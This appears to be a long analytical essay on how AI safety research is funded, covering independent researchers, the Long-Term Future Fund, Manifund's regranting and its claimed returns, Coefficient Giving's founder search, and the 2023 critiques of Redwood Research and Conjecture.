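
When Hobbhahn wrote *Some advice on independent research*, he had been doing independent research alongside his doctorate for about a year and had talked to many people who were considering it. His own experience was great, but he thought results varied enormously. In what he guessed was the usual case, a researcher writes a plausible proposal and a funder with general knowledge of alignment approves it. The project starts well and then hits obstacles. The researcher narrows it, finds it still too ambitious, and settles on a small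 part of the original question. When the money is nearly gone, they publish an unfinished account, receive some kind comments, feel dissatisfied and move on.

Each narrowing of the project was probably reasonable, and a supervisor might well have suggested the same. But a supervisor who had met a similar obstacle before could have said in the second week that there was no way round it. The researcher found this out only in the fourth month.

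If a researcher makes a serious mistake at a random point in a six-month grant and nobody reads the work until the end, the mistake will stand for about three months on average. If the researcher meets a mentor every week and the mentor always notices mistakes, it will stand for three or four days. No mentor notices everything, but a large part of the benefit should come from the first regular reader. Hubinger's hour a week, which cost the fund nothing, may therefore have been among the most valuable parts of Shimi's grant.

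Researchers working alone also repeat what others have already done, or work on questions that the field has good reason to ignore. One person replied to Hobbhahn that when they first took alignment seriously, they wanted to do something entirely original. They did not know enough to tell what would be new or which parts of the problem were likely to be hard. They learned from their mistakes, but because they had expected to contribute something original so early, they became discouraged and put off doing more for a long time. They now think it is better to start by planning to learn.

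Reading more would have helped only somewhat, because much of what alignment researchers know has never been written down. The researcher Rohin Shah once wrote that people could make steady progress if they talked often to someone who had one of the field's research programmes in their head. He hoped the written material would one day be good enough for people to do such work alone. He didn't think it was yet, so he would not have funded the weakest candidates, who were the least likely to get a mentor.

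Eth had similar worries about McCaslin's third grant and explained them partly for the benefit of other independent researchers. He thought the greatest danger was that the research would lose touch with the field's concerns and be worth almost nothing, though he saw no sign of this in her work. He also worried that independent researchers might lack feedback on their projects and skills. Good work done outside an organisation can also go unread because no colleagues share it, and he thought this had happened to hers. He suggested that she post more unfinished work publicly.

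Knowing when to stop a project is perhaps hardest of all. A software developer who moved into AI safety in 2022, expecting the change to take about six months, later counted 453 hours spent over most of a year on one project that began at a research camp. A workshop at a major machine learning conference accepted the resulting paper, but the developer thinks the team should have published what it had when the camp ended, because the extra months did not improve the results. About three weeks' work on a testing project for the UK AI Security Institute led to more than the longer project did, and won one of the institute's bounties. The developer advises taking on projects of one or two months that a senior researcher or the community has approved. The team had several members, so working with others is not enough if nobody is willing to end the project.

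A lone researcher can restore some of these checks. Hobbhahn recommended writing two or three pages on the project's purpose and steps before starting, then asking a more senior person whether it is worthwhile and small enough for one person to do. He also recommended looking for collaborators, joining a programme if accepted, and committing from the outset to publish the results even if nothing worked. But the researcher has to arrange all of this, and those who most need criticism are probably the least likely to find it. Hobbhahn acknowledged that approaching strangers for criticism can feel frightening to a newcomer.

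### When working alone leads somewhere

Hobbhahn noticed that independent research seems to suit almost nobody. Organisations want to hire people who can choose a good agenda, carry it out and correct their own mistakes, and people who can't yet do these things are unlikely to do good research alone. He thought there were exceptions, including students whose main research lies elsewhere, people whose agenda no existing group will take on, and capable people for whom there are no jobs. Another person who replied to him had worked independently because they did not want to move and few organisations would hire someone remotely.

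Some independent researchers have gone on to take jobs or run organisations. Hobbhahn received $30,103 from the fund in February 2022 for AI safety research, and was running Apollo by autumn 2023. He named Neel Nanda, who later joined Google DeepMind, as someone pursuing an independent agenda much as Wentworth had. The former industry team leader who found a post through Hobbhahn's 2023 appeal had a harder time working alone. All three are known because things worked out, and each started with some advantage. Hobbhahn was partway through a doctorate, Nanda had an agenda that others already took seriously, and the third had managed people.

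In 2020, when a donor asked how the fund would help independent researchers stay independent, Gleave said he was pretty happy for it to offer "bridge" money to people who fell just short of what employers wanted and would probably meet it within a few years. Employers avoid risky hires because dismissing people is bad for morale and trial periods take up supervisors' time, and a few months of independent work can give them something to judge. But he did not want a large share of the field to work alone for long, because organisations offer structure and mentorship. If organisations were growing too slowly, he would rather help them grow faster.

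A commenter objected that the founders of the existing safety organisations had had no mentors in AI safety either, and that an organisation is only a formalised collaboration of independent researchers. The history is fair, but it covers only the people whose collaborations lasted and leaves out how many others tried. Bergal was more supportive of funding independent work than Gleave was. She agreed with the same commenter that entry-level jobs were so competitive that rejection was not strong evidence that a person would have done the job badly.

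### The doctorate as an alternative bet

The fund also paid for some doctorates. In the same months as Shimi's grant, it gave Amon Elders $250,000 for a doctorate in computer science with a focus on safety. Elders had five offers, including ones from Oxford and Cambridge, but was not eligible for most of the usual scholarships. Gleave thought that doctorates generally teach research skills well and provide a valuable credential. He was still often reluctant to fund them, because the best candidates can usually get money elsewhere and many who apply to the fund will be people other funders have rejected.

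He also worried about the subject of the research. Students get the most detailed criticism when they work on what the people around them already study, which in most departments is not alignment. He thought this was reasonable at first, as long as they changed direction later. He put the chance that one Oxford student, whose grant the fund was renewing, would not do so within three years at about 25%. A supervisor who catches mistakes early can still lead a student towards questions that don't matter for safety. Researchers working alone can avoid this by choosing the right subject, but they may have nobody to catch their mistakes.

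One critic accused the fund of a double standard. The critic argued that a doctorate can also waste people's talent and make them miserable, and that it lasts five to ten times as long as a typical independent project, so the managers should be five to ten times as hesitant to pay for one. Habryka replied that the risk does not grow in proportion to the time, because many students quit when a doctorate doesn't suit them. He was even more reluctant to recommend graduate school than independent research, and was fairly sure that the fund paid for many more independent researchers than graduate students.

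Of the two grants from 2021, Elders's $250,000 comes to $62,500 a year over four years, almost the same as Shimi's $60,000. Funding a student who leaves after the first year therefore costs about as much as funding a year of failed independent research. The doctorate is the bigger risk only if students who ought to leave stay on, which they may well do because the credential comes at the end. The critic proposed telling independent researchers that they could stop at any time and return what was left of the money. Habryka thought the fund had done this a few times but was not certain.

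### What became of the grantees

There is no public, systematic follow-up of the people the fund paid. In 2023 a donor asked what proportion of people funded to learn new skills were doing useful work several years later. A fund manager answered that nothing was public, that informal internal checks suggested the grants were often quite useful, and that proper evaluations were under way with outside help. The manager also thought it was too early for long-term results because the fund had been making such grants for only a year or two, but conceded the point when the donor cited one from early 2019. No such evaluation appears to have come out since.

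Outsiders would find it hard to do the work themselves. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants, which totalled $1.41 million, or 11% of the money. The managers had good reasons to agree, especially for people early in their careers, but a study relying on public records would miss these grantees.

Bergal did give seven examples of grants that she considered great, including a forecasting platform, a podcast, a forecasting tournament and the programme now called MATS, to which the fund gave $316,000 in June 2022. Vanessa Kosoy is the only one of the seven who is clearly an alignment researcher pursuing her own agenda outside a university, and MIRI was paying half of her stipend. This is a short list of favourites and not a measurement, but the person who knew the grants best mostly did not pick researchers working alone.

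The fund is now closing. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), its last head, Caleb Parikh, wrote that other funders now make many grants of this kind, and that he and his colleagues had found more valuable things to do. Grants to individuals were also among the unusual grants that created legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism and took a disproportionate amount of time, and he found himself limiting what he would consider in order to avoid trouble. About $2.8 million of the remaining money will go to existing applicants and other projects, much of it through a new funding platform that Habryka has started. About $0.9 million more will help launch a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

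The successor has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, as Bergal had wanted for the old fund. Parikh doubts that full-time grantmakers make the best judges, because they spend too little time doing research or building organisations to develop deep views of their own. EA Funds says individuals can still apply at any time, but its main reason for the new fund is a shortage of organisations. It argues that training programmes are already far more plentiful than help for founders. It expects most of the new fund's grants to achieve little or nothing and a few to achieve enough to justify the rest. Lundin's team has promised quarterly reports that assess the grants' impact, with the first due before the end of 2026.

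## Open Philanthropy and Manifund as seed funders of new groups

A five-person research group needs far more money than the Long-Term Future Fund usually gave an individual, so Open Philanthropy was the obvious place for most would-be founders to ask in 2023. Ajeya Cotra was the only person there who worked mainly on funding technical safety research. In September 2023 she replied at length to Hobbhahn's *There should be more AI safety orgs*. She wrote that she would be excited to fund some new organisations, but that someone who read the post and started one would not necessarily find it easy to get money from her.

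### The higher bar for founders

Cotra's workload was part of the problem. She had begun making grants in November 2022 and spent the first few months on applicants affected by the collapse of FTX. Since then, existing grantees and proposals referred by advisers had taken up much of her time. She had no team, though one person was due to join that October. She had avoided an open call for proposals because she could not have kept up with the applications.

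But she also had doubts about seed funding itself. In Open Philanthropy's experience, new organisations often brought complications that academic research and career-transition grants did not, particularly when the founders were younger and less experienced. Open Philanthropy therefore set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding the same person's doctorate or career change.

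Cotra did not say what the complications were, but some are easy to guess. When a grant to a group of five ends, five people need new jobs instead of the one who would after a career grant, and four of them may have had no say in the decisions that lost the funding. The founder has to hire people, run a payroll and comply with employment and charity law, often for the first time. A university does most of this for its academics, and its staff can usually complain to somebody other than their boss. A new group can find an established charity to act as its legal host and manage its money, as Hobbhahn suggested, but the founder still has to decide who to hire and what to do when a hire goes badly.

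Closing a group is probably harder still. If a funder supplies most of a group's budget, people will lose their jobs if it declines to renew, so the funder may support a mediocre group for longer than it would a mediocre researcher. In the earlier break-even calculation, h, the expected harm to others, is higher for founding a group than for a career grant, so it would make sense to ask more of a founder than of a student even if they were equally able.

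Cotra said she was very uncertain how to think about new research organisations, and that nobody senior had had time to develop a clear position. She would have to think through each proposal from scratch, which made her more hesitant to start. A promising group could therefore fail to get money in 2023 even if nobody had decided it was not worth funding.

Her hesitation mattered more because other funders looked to her employer, Open Philanthropy, when deciding what to support. A Long-Term Future Fund manager replied to the same post that most other funders with similar goals lacked either the technical knowledge or the nerve to back projects that Open Philanthropy wasn't funding. The manager also guessed that, even with twice the donations, the fund would rather pay more independent researchers than support most new organisations.

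### How Manifund makes early grants

The manager named Manifund as an exception. Manifund is a funding platform that has run an AI safety regranting programme every year since 2023. It gives budgets to individuals, called regrantors, who can fund applicants' public proposals on their own judgement. Manifund's staff check that each grant is legitimate, legal and in line with its mission before releasing the money. The names of the regrantor and the recipient are public. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million.

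Regrantors can sometimes act quickly because they already know the applicant. In 2023 four of them gave $143,200 to the researchers who became Timaeus, a junior-led alignment group. The largest contributor, Evan Hubinger, had mentored Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland, at MATS. Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, called this the sweet spot for regranting, because a donor who trusts Hubinger's judgement can also benefit from what he knows privately. Cotra would have had to investigate such a group from the beginning, while Hubinger had already watched Hoogland work. But applicants whom no regrantor knows are not much better off than they would be applying to a foundation.

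Regrantors could also hesitate. Austin Chen, one of Manifund's founders, recalled in a note to Richardson's review that regrantors had played a "game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo Research. Everyone thought the two groups were obviously good, but nobody was sure whose budget the money should come from.

### The 53-fold return

When Manifund appealed for donations in 2026, it described six early successes from the programme.

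| Recipient | Regrants | Situation when funded |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | $335,000 | Eight-person organisation with $2 million from other funders |
| WMDP, a test of AI models' hazardous knowledge | $190,000 | Project by a doctoral student and an undergraduate |
| Timaeus | $143,000 | Planned six-month project with no earlier research funding |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast | $38,000 | Part-time, on about $35,000 a year |
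| Joseph Bloom and Neuronpedia, an interpretability tool | $27,500 | An independent researcher and a project with no earlier funding |
| Rob Long, who studies AI consciousness | $7,200 | Needed five weeks' pay to do research instead of applying for jobs |

These regrants come to about $741,000, or 14% of the $5.2 million that Manifund has budgeted for regranting since it began. Its appeal doesn't give the total number of grants or discuss failures, although it links to a public list of every regrant. Manifund reasons that giving is "hits-based", so a few successes can prove the programme's value. This is fair in principle, since one large enough success would outweigh any number of failures, but it makes the case depend entirely on how Manifund measures those successes.

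In *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), Manifund estimated the return on funding Timaeus as if it were a company. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. In June 2026 it announced a merger into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but Manifund credited Timaeus with only 20% of the money, or $32 million, because Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, may deserve much of the credit. The $32 million is about 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023. At that rate, the regrantors' $143,000 would have become $7.6 million, more than Manifund's entire regranting budget to date.

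The result is fragile even if we accept its assumptions. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, only $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing the group needs. If we count only the guaranteed $108 million, the return falls to 36-fold and the regrants are worth about $5.15 million, slightly less than the budget they are supposed to repay.

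Manifund also assumed that Timaeus would have sold the same share of itself every year, but didn't account for how each sale would shrink earlier investors' stakes. Timaeus raised money in 2024 and 2025 before the 2026 grant, so if it had sold a share s each year, the return would be 53 × (1 − s)³. If s is 20%, the return is about 27-fold and the regrants are worth $3.9 million. They repay the whole budget only if s is below about 12%.

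The larger problem is that this method treats money raised as value created. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, so a group could raise much more than before without having improved. One funder also set Resolution's "price" in a single decision. The return mostly reflects the skill of Manifund's regrantors in anticipating what Coefficient Giving would later want to fund. It doesn't measure how much their grants reduced the risk from AI.

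The calculation also credits the early donors with growth that might have happened without them. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have got its later funding anyway, though this was not guaranteed, and that the regrants had brought it into existence several months sooner. Hoogland agreed that the regrants had sped things up by several months, but was also fairly sure that public backing from regrantors had helped him win later grants. An early start and an endorsement can help a new group a lot, but they probably don't account for all the money it later raises.

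Manifund chose its own examples for a fundraising appeal after the results were known. It asked the AI model Claude to rank its regrants and used those ranked first to fifth and eighth. Claude was also ranking them in retrospect, so its list cannot show whether anyone could have picked out the successes in 2023.

In 2025, before the merger, Richardson named Timaeus and ChinaTalk among three favourite regrants, which is somewhat better evidence that hindsight does not explain everything. Both had attracted other funders by then, so this was not a blind prediction, but Manifund had singled out Timaeus before Resolution was funded. The third favourite, a survey of AI safety research, is not among the six from 2026. A fairer test would follow up every regrant from 2023, which somebody outside Manifund could do because the list is public.

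Richardson also discussed three regrants that "maybe weren't a good fit", although Chen added that Manifund was not calling them bad grants. One was $200,000 for a confidential benchmark at Epoch AI, an established organisation, and another was $250,000 that a regrantor gave to a project at the organisation he ran. The third, which is more relevant to inexperienced founders, was $100,000 to SaferAI, a policy group, in February 2025. Richardson worried that SaferAI's leaders lacked the experience to manage its rapid growth, especially if they hired more junior staff, but he did not report that any problems had occurred. Adam Gleave, who made the grant, shared the concern, which SaferAI had raised in its own proposal, but he still supported the grant. Richardson was new to Manifund and had little confidence in a judgement made within months of the grant.

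Only a small part of Manifund's record concerns junior people starting alignment groups. Apollo already had $2 million, and several of the other successes were individuals or projects. Timaeus is the only alignment research organisation in the table that got its first research money from Manifund.

### Coefficient Giving looks for founders

Open Philanthropy kept its higher bar for new organisations when it did hold an open call. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months, in grants that would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants started with a 300-word expression of interest and could ask for money to found a research organisation, but the funder warned that such grants would need more due diligence and face a higher bar than other grants. The warning also covered new teams inside existing organisations. An existing organisation would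 already handle payroll and legal duties, so the concern must have gone beyond these, presumably to the people who would lead the team.

By March 2026 the funder was more enthusiastic about creating organisations. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that helping to create a grantee takes far more work per dollar at first but can have larger benefits later. He added that for many of the best grants, staff first had to recruit a founder or, in effect, incubate the organisation.

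Berger gave MATS as an example of how early grants can grow in value. Open Philanthropy first funded it in 2019, with $250,000, when it was a side project run by some students. Its first cohort had five fellows and was run without permanent full-time staff. Berger, whose wife now works at MATS, picked this example knowing how it had turned out, much as Manifund did with Timaeus. Still, Open Philanthropy had successfully backed inexperienced organisers several years before Cotra explained why it was wary of them.

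Coefficient Giving then moved staff towards this kind of work, closing one of its calls for proposals to free them. Its May recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), described how its grantmakers identify something the field lacks, headhunt a strong founder and help the new project start quickly. In September it launched Project Tailwind, its call for founders, and the organisation's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) presented creating missing organisations as part of its job. Approvals had also become faster, and a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigates it.

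Coefficient Giving has clearly moved away from Cotra's caution about new organisations, but it shows much less sign of having dropped her caution about inexperienced founders. It particularly wants staff at the leading AI companies to start projects. Its two prominent examples of fast grants to new organisations are those to Irving's group and to Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician who is setting up an institute to encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. Neither Irving nor Tsimerman is early in his career, though both may still have a lot to learn about running an organisation.

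Headhunting also changes who chooses the agenda, because a funder that headhunts a founder already knows roughly what the organisation should do. Hobbhahn wanted funders to back small groups while they worked out their own ideas. Berger warned that a funder can start to treat grantees almost like subcontractors and overlook the things they know better than the funder does.

### Kairos and the use of intermediaries

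Some of the support for less established founders may now come through intermediaries. Kairos (2026), which runs training programmes and supports university groups, has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years. It plans to use the money to expand those programmes and to open an incubator, Kairos Labs, in early 2027. Kairos does not say how much will go to the incubator. Kairos Labs will give new projects hands-on help that a busy grantmaker cannot provide.

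A junior alignment group may not benefit much from Kairos's incubator. Kairos sees the main gap in support for non-technical projects whose founders already know the field well, since technical projects have other incubators. In a published conversation with Chen, Oliver Habryka said he had advised perhaps two dozen people not to start incubators, usually because they had never produced anything valuable in the area where they wanted to help others. Kairos can reasonably answer this objection for training and field-building, which it has done since 2024. It counts about 80 people who took full-time AI safety jobs after its programmes, and believes it strongly influenced many of them. Its answer would be weaker if it tried to incubate alignment research.

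Kairos is also a young organisation, and it grew from three staff in January 2026 to 12 by the time it announced the grant. It wants 18 by the end of the year. Growth like this worried Richardson at SaferAI, although Kairos plans to hire senior staff and build a proper operations team. Kairos also credits Coefficient Giving with pushing it to be ambitious and substantially shaping its strategy. The funder has therefore kept much of its influence over the plan while leaving Kairos to choose founders and deal with their problems. This arrangement could easily shift the risks of inexperienced founders onto Kairos, though Coefficient Giving has not presented it as a way to do so.

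Berger agreed that regranting can be very valuable, but doubted that moving grantmakers from his payroll to a grantee's would generally be much more efficient. An incubator at least adds help after the grant, though it still needs experienced people to provide that help.

### Too few grantmakers to follow up

According to a rough estimate from March 2026, 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time. If 60 people split the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit this year, each would be responsible for almost $17 million. Coefficient Giving told applicants that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year and fund dozens or hundreds of people.

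As at the Long-Term Future Fund, nobody can supervise that many people closely. Even two hours a month on each of 40 grants would take half of a grantmaker's working time.

Scott Alexander, who has made grants part-time himself, asked why Coefficient Giving was so short of grantmakers when he could name five established organisations that could each use another $10 million. The reply gave several possible reasons, including that some grantees were waiting for a review that staff had no time to do. The funder also lacked the capacity to re-examine every grantee's needs every few months. If established organisations have to wait for a review, a grantmaker seems unlikely to notice when a new group's founder is managing people badly.

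A funder can build some oversight into a grant, as Coefficient Giving did by making $52 million of Resolution's funding conditional. A junior group could get six months of funding, with the rest released once it had hired sensibly and produced something worth reading. But someone competent would still have to check that the group had met these conditions, and small grants to new groups need a lot of checking for their size.

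Coefficient Giving could also hire more junior grantmakers. Several of its successful grantmakers joined straight after university or around graduate school. Like research organisations, though, it can take on only so many junior people before it needs experienced ones to manage them. Manifund would rather add part-time regrantors, arguing that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. These regrantors may well find good groups that a foundation would miss, but they would do less to provide supervision, because most have demanding jobs elsewhere. A mentor like Hubinger is useful to a group after the grant only if he keeps seeing its members.

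New groups also depend on a few donors whose fortunes may fall together. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large AI safety funder, planned to give $20 million to $40 million, according to *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), so it could not replace much of Coefficient Giving's money. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspected that the main donors held much of their wealth in AI, and asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted had got an answer of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher. A crash could leave many young organisations without money at once. Grantmakers would then have to decide which to rescue, as Cotra did with FTX's applicants in her first months, but with many more employees awaiting the decision.

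## Redwood Research and Conjecture, two young laboratories criticised in 2023

Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area, started with far more money than most new alignment groups ever raise. Open Philanthropy gave it $10 million in 2021, the year it began, and another $10 million in 2022. Conjecture, a London company founded a few months after Redwood, raised about $10 million in 2022, mostly from venture capitalists. Both hired quickly and then gave up their first research plans.

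In 2023 an anonymous group calling itself Omega published long critiques of both laboratories. Its members included two technical AI safety researchers, one of them junior. In the critique of Redwood, *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), the group wrote that signing their names would be professionally unwise, and warned readers not to assume that they were unbiased or had nothing to gain. The group set out to review organisations with more than $10 million a year in funding, so these laboratories were much larger than the five-person groups Hobbhahn wanted to see.

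The critics' anonymity makes some of their charges hard to weigh. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* objected that people should be able to face their accusers, and that anonymous demands to stop an organisation's hiring and funding invite abuse. Under *Omega's Shortform*, a commenter whom others address as Oli disagreed strongly with both critiques but still wanted more people to scrutinise organisations in the field. The laboratories' leaders accepted many of the charges, and those are the safest to rely on.

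| | Redwood | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Non-profit | For-profit company |
| Founded | Mid-2021 | Late 2021 |
| Money received by the time of the critique | About $21 million, a third of it for a shared office | About $10 million |
| Staff at the start | About 6 | 4 |
| Largest staff | About 20, including interns | At least 22 |
| First research | Training a language model to avoid one kind of output very reliably | Interpretability and theories of how language models behave |

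### Redwood's fast growth

Two of Redwood's leaders, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, discussed its history at length in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* around mid-2025 and were unusually frank about its early years. Shlegeris was Redwood's chief technology officer at the time of the critique, and Greenblatt had joined at the end of 2021.

Neither Shlegeris nor Nate Thomas, the chief executive, had a long record in machine learning. Thomas had a doctorate in physics and had published some machine learning papers. Shlegeris had worked as a software engineer and then as a researcher at MIRI for two years, where the work had little in common with modern machine learning. The most experienced machine learning researcher on the staff had spent four years at OpenAI. Two more senior people advised part-time: Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, and Paul Christiano, who had led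 an alignment team at OpenAI and sat on Redwood's board. A co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy also sat on the board.

Thomas and Shlegeris made most of the hiring decisions. They planned to double the technical staff every six months because money was plentiful, many talented people wanted to work on AI safety, and the two expected to become better than others at managing large numbers of them. They completed the first doubling by January 2022 and, counting interns, nearly completed the second by that summer. Shlegeris now calls the plan foolish.

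Redwood trained newcomers as well as hiring them. In December 2021, about 40 people came to Berkeley for its first Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, a three-week course modelled partly on a programming course Shlegeris had taken at 19. Shlegeris thinks perhaps most of the people who attended Redwood's bootcamps now work on AI safety, though he accepts that many would have done so anyway. Greenblatt came to Redwood through the first bootcamp, which he wrote teaching material for and helped to teach.

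### Two research programmes that disappointed

Redwood's first project was to train a language model that would almost never continue a story in a way that had somebody getting hurt. The staff hoped to show that training could make a chosen kind of catastrophe extremely rare. They hired contractors to look for stories that would make the model fail, then trained it on those stories. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper on the project, but the model still failed when staff sampled its outputs at random.

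Redwood's first announcement also overstated the results. After complaints, including from Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky, the staff published an apology with more careful conclusions. Shlegeris blames the pressure he felt to look strong while Redwood and Anthropic were competing for the same recruits. He wishes he had assumed that the team's first paper would be bad and picked a one-month project.

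In late 2021, however, Redwood's leaders thought the project had gone well. They kept part of the team on it and moved the rest to mechanistic interpretability. A year later the staff had a way to score how well an explanation accounted for a model's behaviour. They tried it on various explanations that researchers had proposed, and the scores were unimpressive. Meanwhile, Greenblatt had been studying how very small models choose between "is" and "was", and had found a mess of overlapping rules of thumb that nobody could describe neatly.

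Redwood was running another training programme at the time, in which 30 to 50 junior people, by Omega's count, applied its interpretability methods. Shlegeris remembers walking around the empty classroom during the programme's week off and wondering whether this research deserved so much effort. He now thinks Redwood should not have worked on interpretability at all. Greenblatt thinks many of the mistakes happened because he and Shlegeris were not yet very good researchers and had poor instincts about what to try first and when to give up.

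### Omega's charges and Redwood's replies

Omega published its critique at the end of March 2023. By then Redwood had ten researchers, down from a peak of 15, not counting interns, and about ten people had been laid off or had resigned.

The critics' main charge was that Redwood had too few senior machine learning researchers. They thought this had contributed to two changes of direction that led to several people losing their jobs. They called the failure of the first project wholly unsurprising, because hundreds or even thousands of researchers had failed to solve similar problems over almost a decade. They thought Redwood would probably have saved considerable time and money by reading more and getting more advice from specialists.

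Thomas replied that the staff had reviewed the literature and consulted experts before starting. Steinhardt defended the choice of problem but not how Redwood went about it. He said that after the NeurIPS paper, he and the staff tried simpler versions for several months, when they should have known within one or two that the approach was not working. Some of the delay came from not knowing the literature, and they were once stuck for weeks on something equivalent to a known problem. But Steinhardt rated Shlegeris above most people with doctorates in machine learning, despite his weakness in running experiments, which led some of the critics to think better of Shlegeris.

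Omega's second criticism was that Redwood had produced too little for its funding. Omega thought Redwood's best paper was no more impressive than one written mainly by two independent researchers, or another by two doctoral students, although it admitted to picking these from the best work done elsewhere. It also estimated that Redwood had 3.5 times the funding of CHAI, an alignment group at Berkeley, without producing 3.5 times as much.

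This ratio seems to include the money for Constellation, an office that Redwood ran for several organisations. Without it, Redwood had about $6.6 million a year, a little over twice CHAI's $3 million. The comparison looks worse for Redwood per person. CHAI had 24 research staff, so it received about $125,000 for each, or $250,000 if we count only the half who worked on catastrophic risks. Redwood had ten researchers, so it received $660,000 for each. Omega put Redwood's salaries for junior and mid-level engineers at $150,000 to $250,000, so salaries account for less than half of that amount. Some of the rest presumably went to the training programmes, and Redwood may not have spent it all.

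Steinhardt objected that judging by output in this way would make any ambitious research programme look bad early on. This is a fair warning about the method, but Thomas largely accepted the conclusion. He wrote that nobody should be satisfied with Redwood's rate of output, and that weak management was a substantial part of the reason.

Omega's third charge concerned working conditions. The critics had heard of several cases in which Redwood dismissed people after a personal difficulty or a conflict at work made them temporarily less productive. They also described high rates of burnout and work trials of up to four months.

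Redwood told the critics privately that it disagreed that its leaders did not see work culture as a priority. The critics also heard that Redwood was changing who managed its researchers and adopting a norm of two months' notice or feedback before dismissals. One person commented that they had learned from an automated email that Redwood had ended their short contract early, though after talking to Shlegeris they attributed this to poor communication.

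Thomas did not directly address the dismissals in his reply. He said he felt bad that some staff had had an unexpectedly bad experience, and he attributed this to Redwood growing too fast, which he thought was its most important error. Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra had both raised this concern with him several times, but he had worried that waiting for a clearer research plan would slow learning and deny people a chance to contribute.

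### From twenty people to two, and back to twelve

Redwood kept shrinking after the critique. Some people left because they cared most about interpretability, and others because their projects were going badly. Shlegeris wanted some of them to go. By late 2023, when the staff wrote the first paper of a new research programme, only four worked full-time. Redwood's later research is mostly about how developers can safely use AI systems that might be working against them.

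The idea took shape after a meeting in which Cotra asked what Shlegeris and Greenblatt would do if they had to align powerful AI systems right away. Two or three people finished the first paper in about four months. Shlegeris and Greenblatt then seriously considered closing Redwood and joining AI companies to put the work into practice. When staff asked about job security, the two told them they had none. For a time only Shlegeris and Greenblatt were left. By about mid-2025 Redwood had 12 full-time employees, plus interns and MATS fellows. That November, Kidd listed Redwood among safety founders' successes.

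The account of this recovery comes mainly from Shlegeris and Greenblatt, who led it. But they criticise their own work harshly elsewhere in the conversation, which makes their satisfaction with the later research easier to believe.

### Conjecture's first eighteen months

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture. Leahy, the chief executive, had a computer science degree and two years of professional machine learning experience. He and Black had helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that released large language models. Only Alfour had much experience running a company, having led a software firm of more than 30 people.

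Conjecture divided its research into separate projects to keep dangerous ideas from spreading, and only Leahy had access to all of them. Omega worried that employees could not judge the company's strategy if they did not know what their colleagues were doing. The founders held most of the voting shares, so neither the investors nor the staff could easily overrule them.

From March to November 2022, Conjecture's researchers worked on interpretability and on theories of language models, often publishing early findings online. The company also ran an incubator for alignment researchers. It then switched to "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build AI systems that reason in limited, human-like ways. Several interpretability researchers left after the switch. In early 2023 Conjecture released Verbalize, a transcription service. Omega guessed that about a third of the staff were working on products.

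Omega thought most of Conjecture's published research was low quality, and wrote that all of it together would not meet the standard of a workshop paper. It later explained that its scepticism came partly from the limited research record of the staff and leaders. In another reply, Omega said that it was criticising the lack of any senior technical expert, and had not commented on Leahy's leadership skills. It also thought Conjecture had grown too quickly and had no clear plan for balancing profit with safety. Omega said much less about working conditions at Conjecture than at Redwood, but warned that junior staff would get little mentoring.

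The most serious accusation was that Leahy and the company had misrepresented themselves to investors and governments. Omega relied partly on people who wanted their accounts kept confidential, so outsiders could not check the accusation.

Conjecture's leaders called the critique a hit piece and declined to answer it point by point, partly because Omega had left out details they needed to do so. They believed most of the critique came from private discussions with funders in August 2022, though Omega said over 90% came from public information and its own views. They also suspected that the accusations reflected a disagreement about strategy, since Conjecture had criticised other safety groups for supporting the leading AI companies. But they agreed that their research output had been weak, and had said so publicly before.

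A commenter with no stake in Conjecture thought Omega was judging it by the wrong standard. The company had been trying short projects to find one worth pursuing, so most of its posts were never meant to be finished papers. Omega replied that it generally liked this approach, but that $10 million and about twenty people were a lot to support on speculation alone.

### Inexperience, growth or a hard problem

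Redwood's failures do not show that more experienced leaders would have chosen better problems. Christiano himself had proposed one of Redwood's original projects and thought the move into interpretability was reasonable. Omega's best argument against the first project was that hundreds of specialists had failed at similar problems for almost a decade. If so, putting specialists in charge would probably not have been enough, which counts against Omega's own explanation.

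Experience would probably have helped more with knowing when to stop. Steinhardt and Greenblatt both describe people who took too long to see that something was not working, and Hobbhahn describes the typical independent researcher the same way. A part-time adviser can also notice this, but has fewer chances to.

As staff numbers grew, slow decisions wasted more work. If a project runs three months too long, a team of two loses six months of work and a team of twenty loses five years. Stopping is also harder with a large staff, because the leaders have to find everyone something else to do or let them go.

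Thomas treats fast growth as the cause of Redwood's other management problems, but the decision to grow came partly from inexperience. More experienced people warned him against it, and he went ahead. Open Philanthropy provided most of the funding and was represented on the board, so it was better placed than almost any funder to insist on slower growth, but it relied on persuasion and Redwood kept growing. This gives reason to doubt that advisers and a good board can make up for a founder's inexperience.

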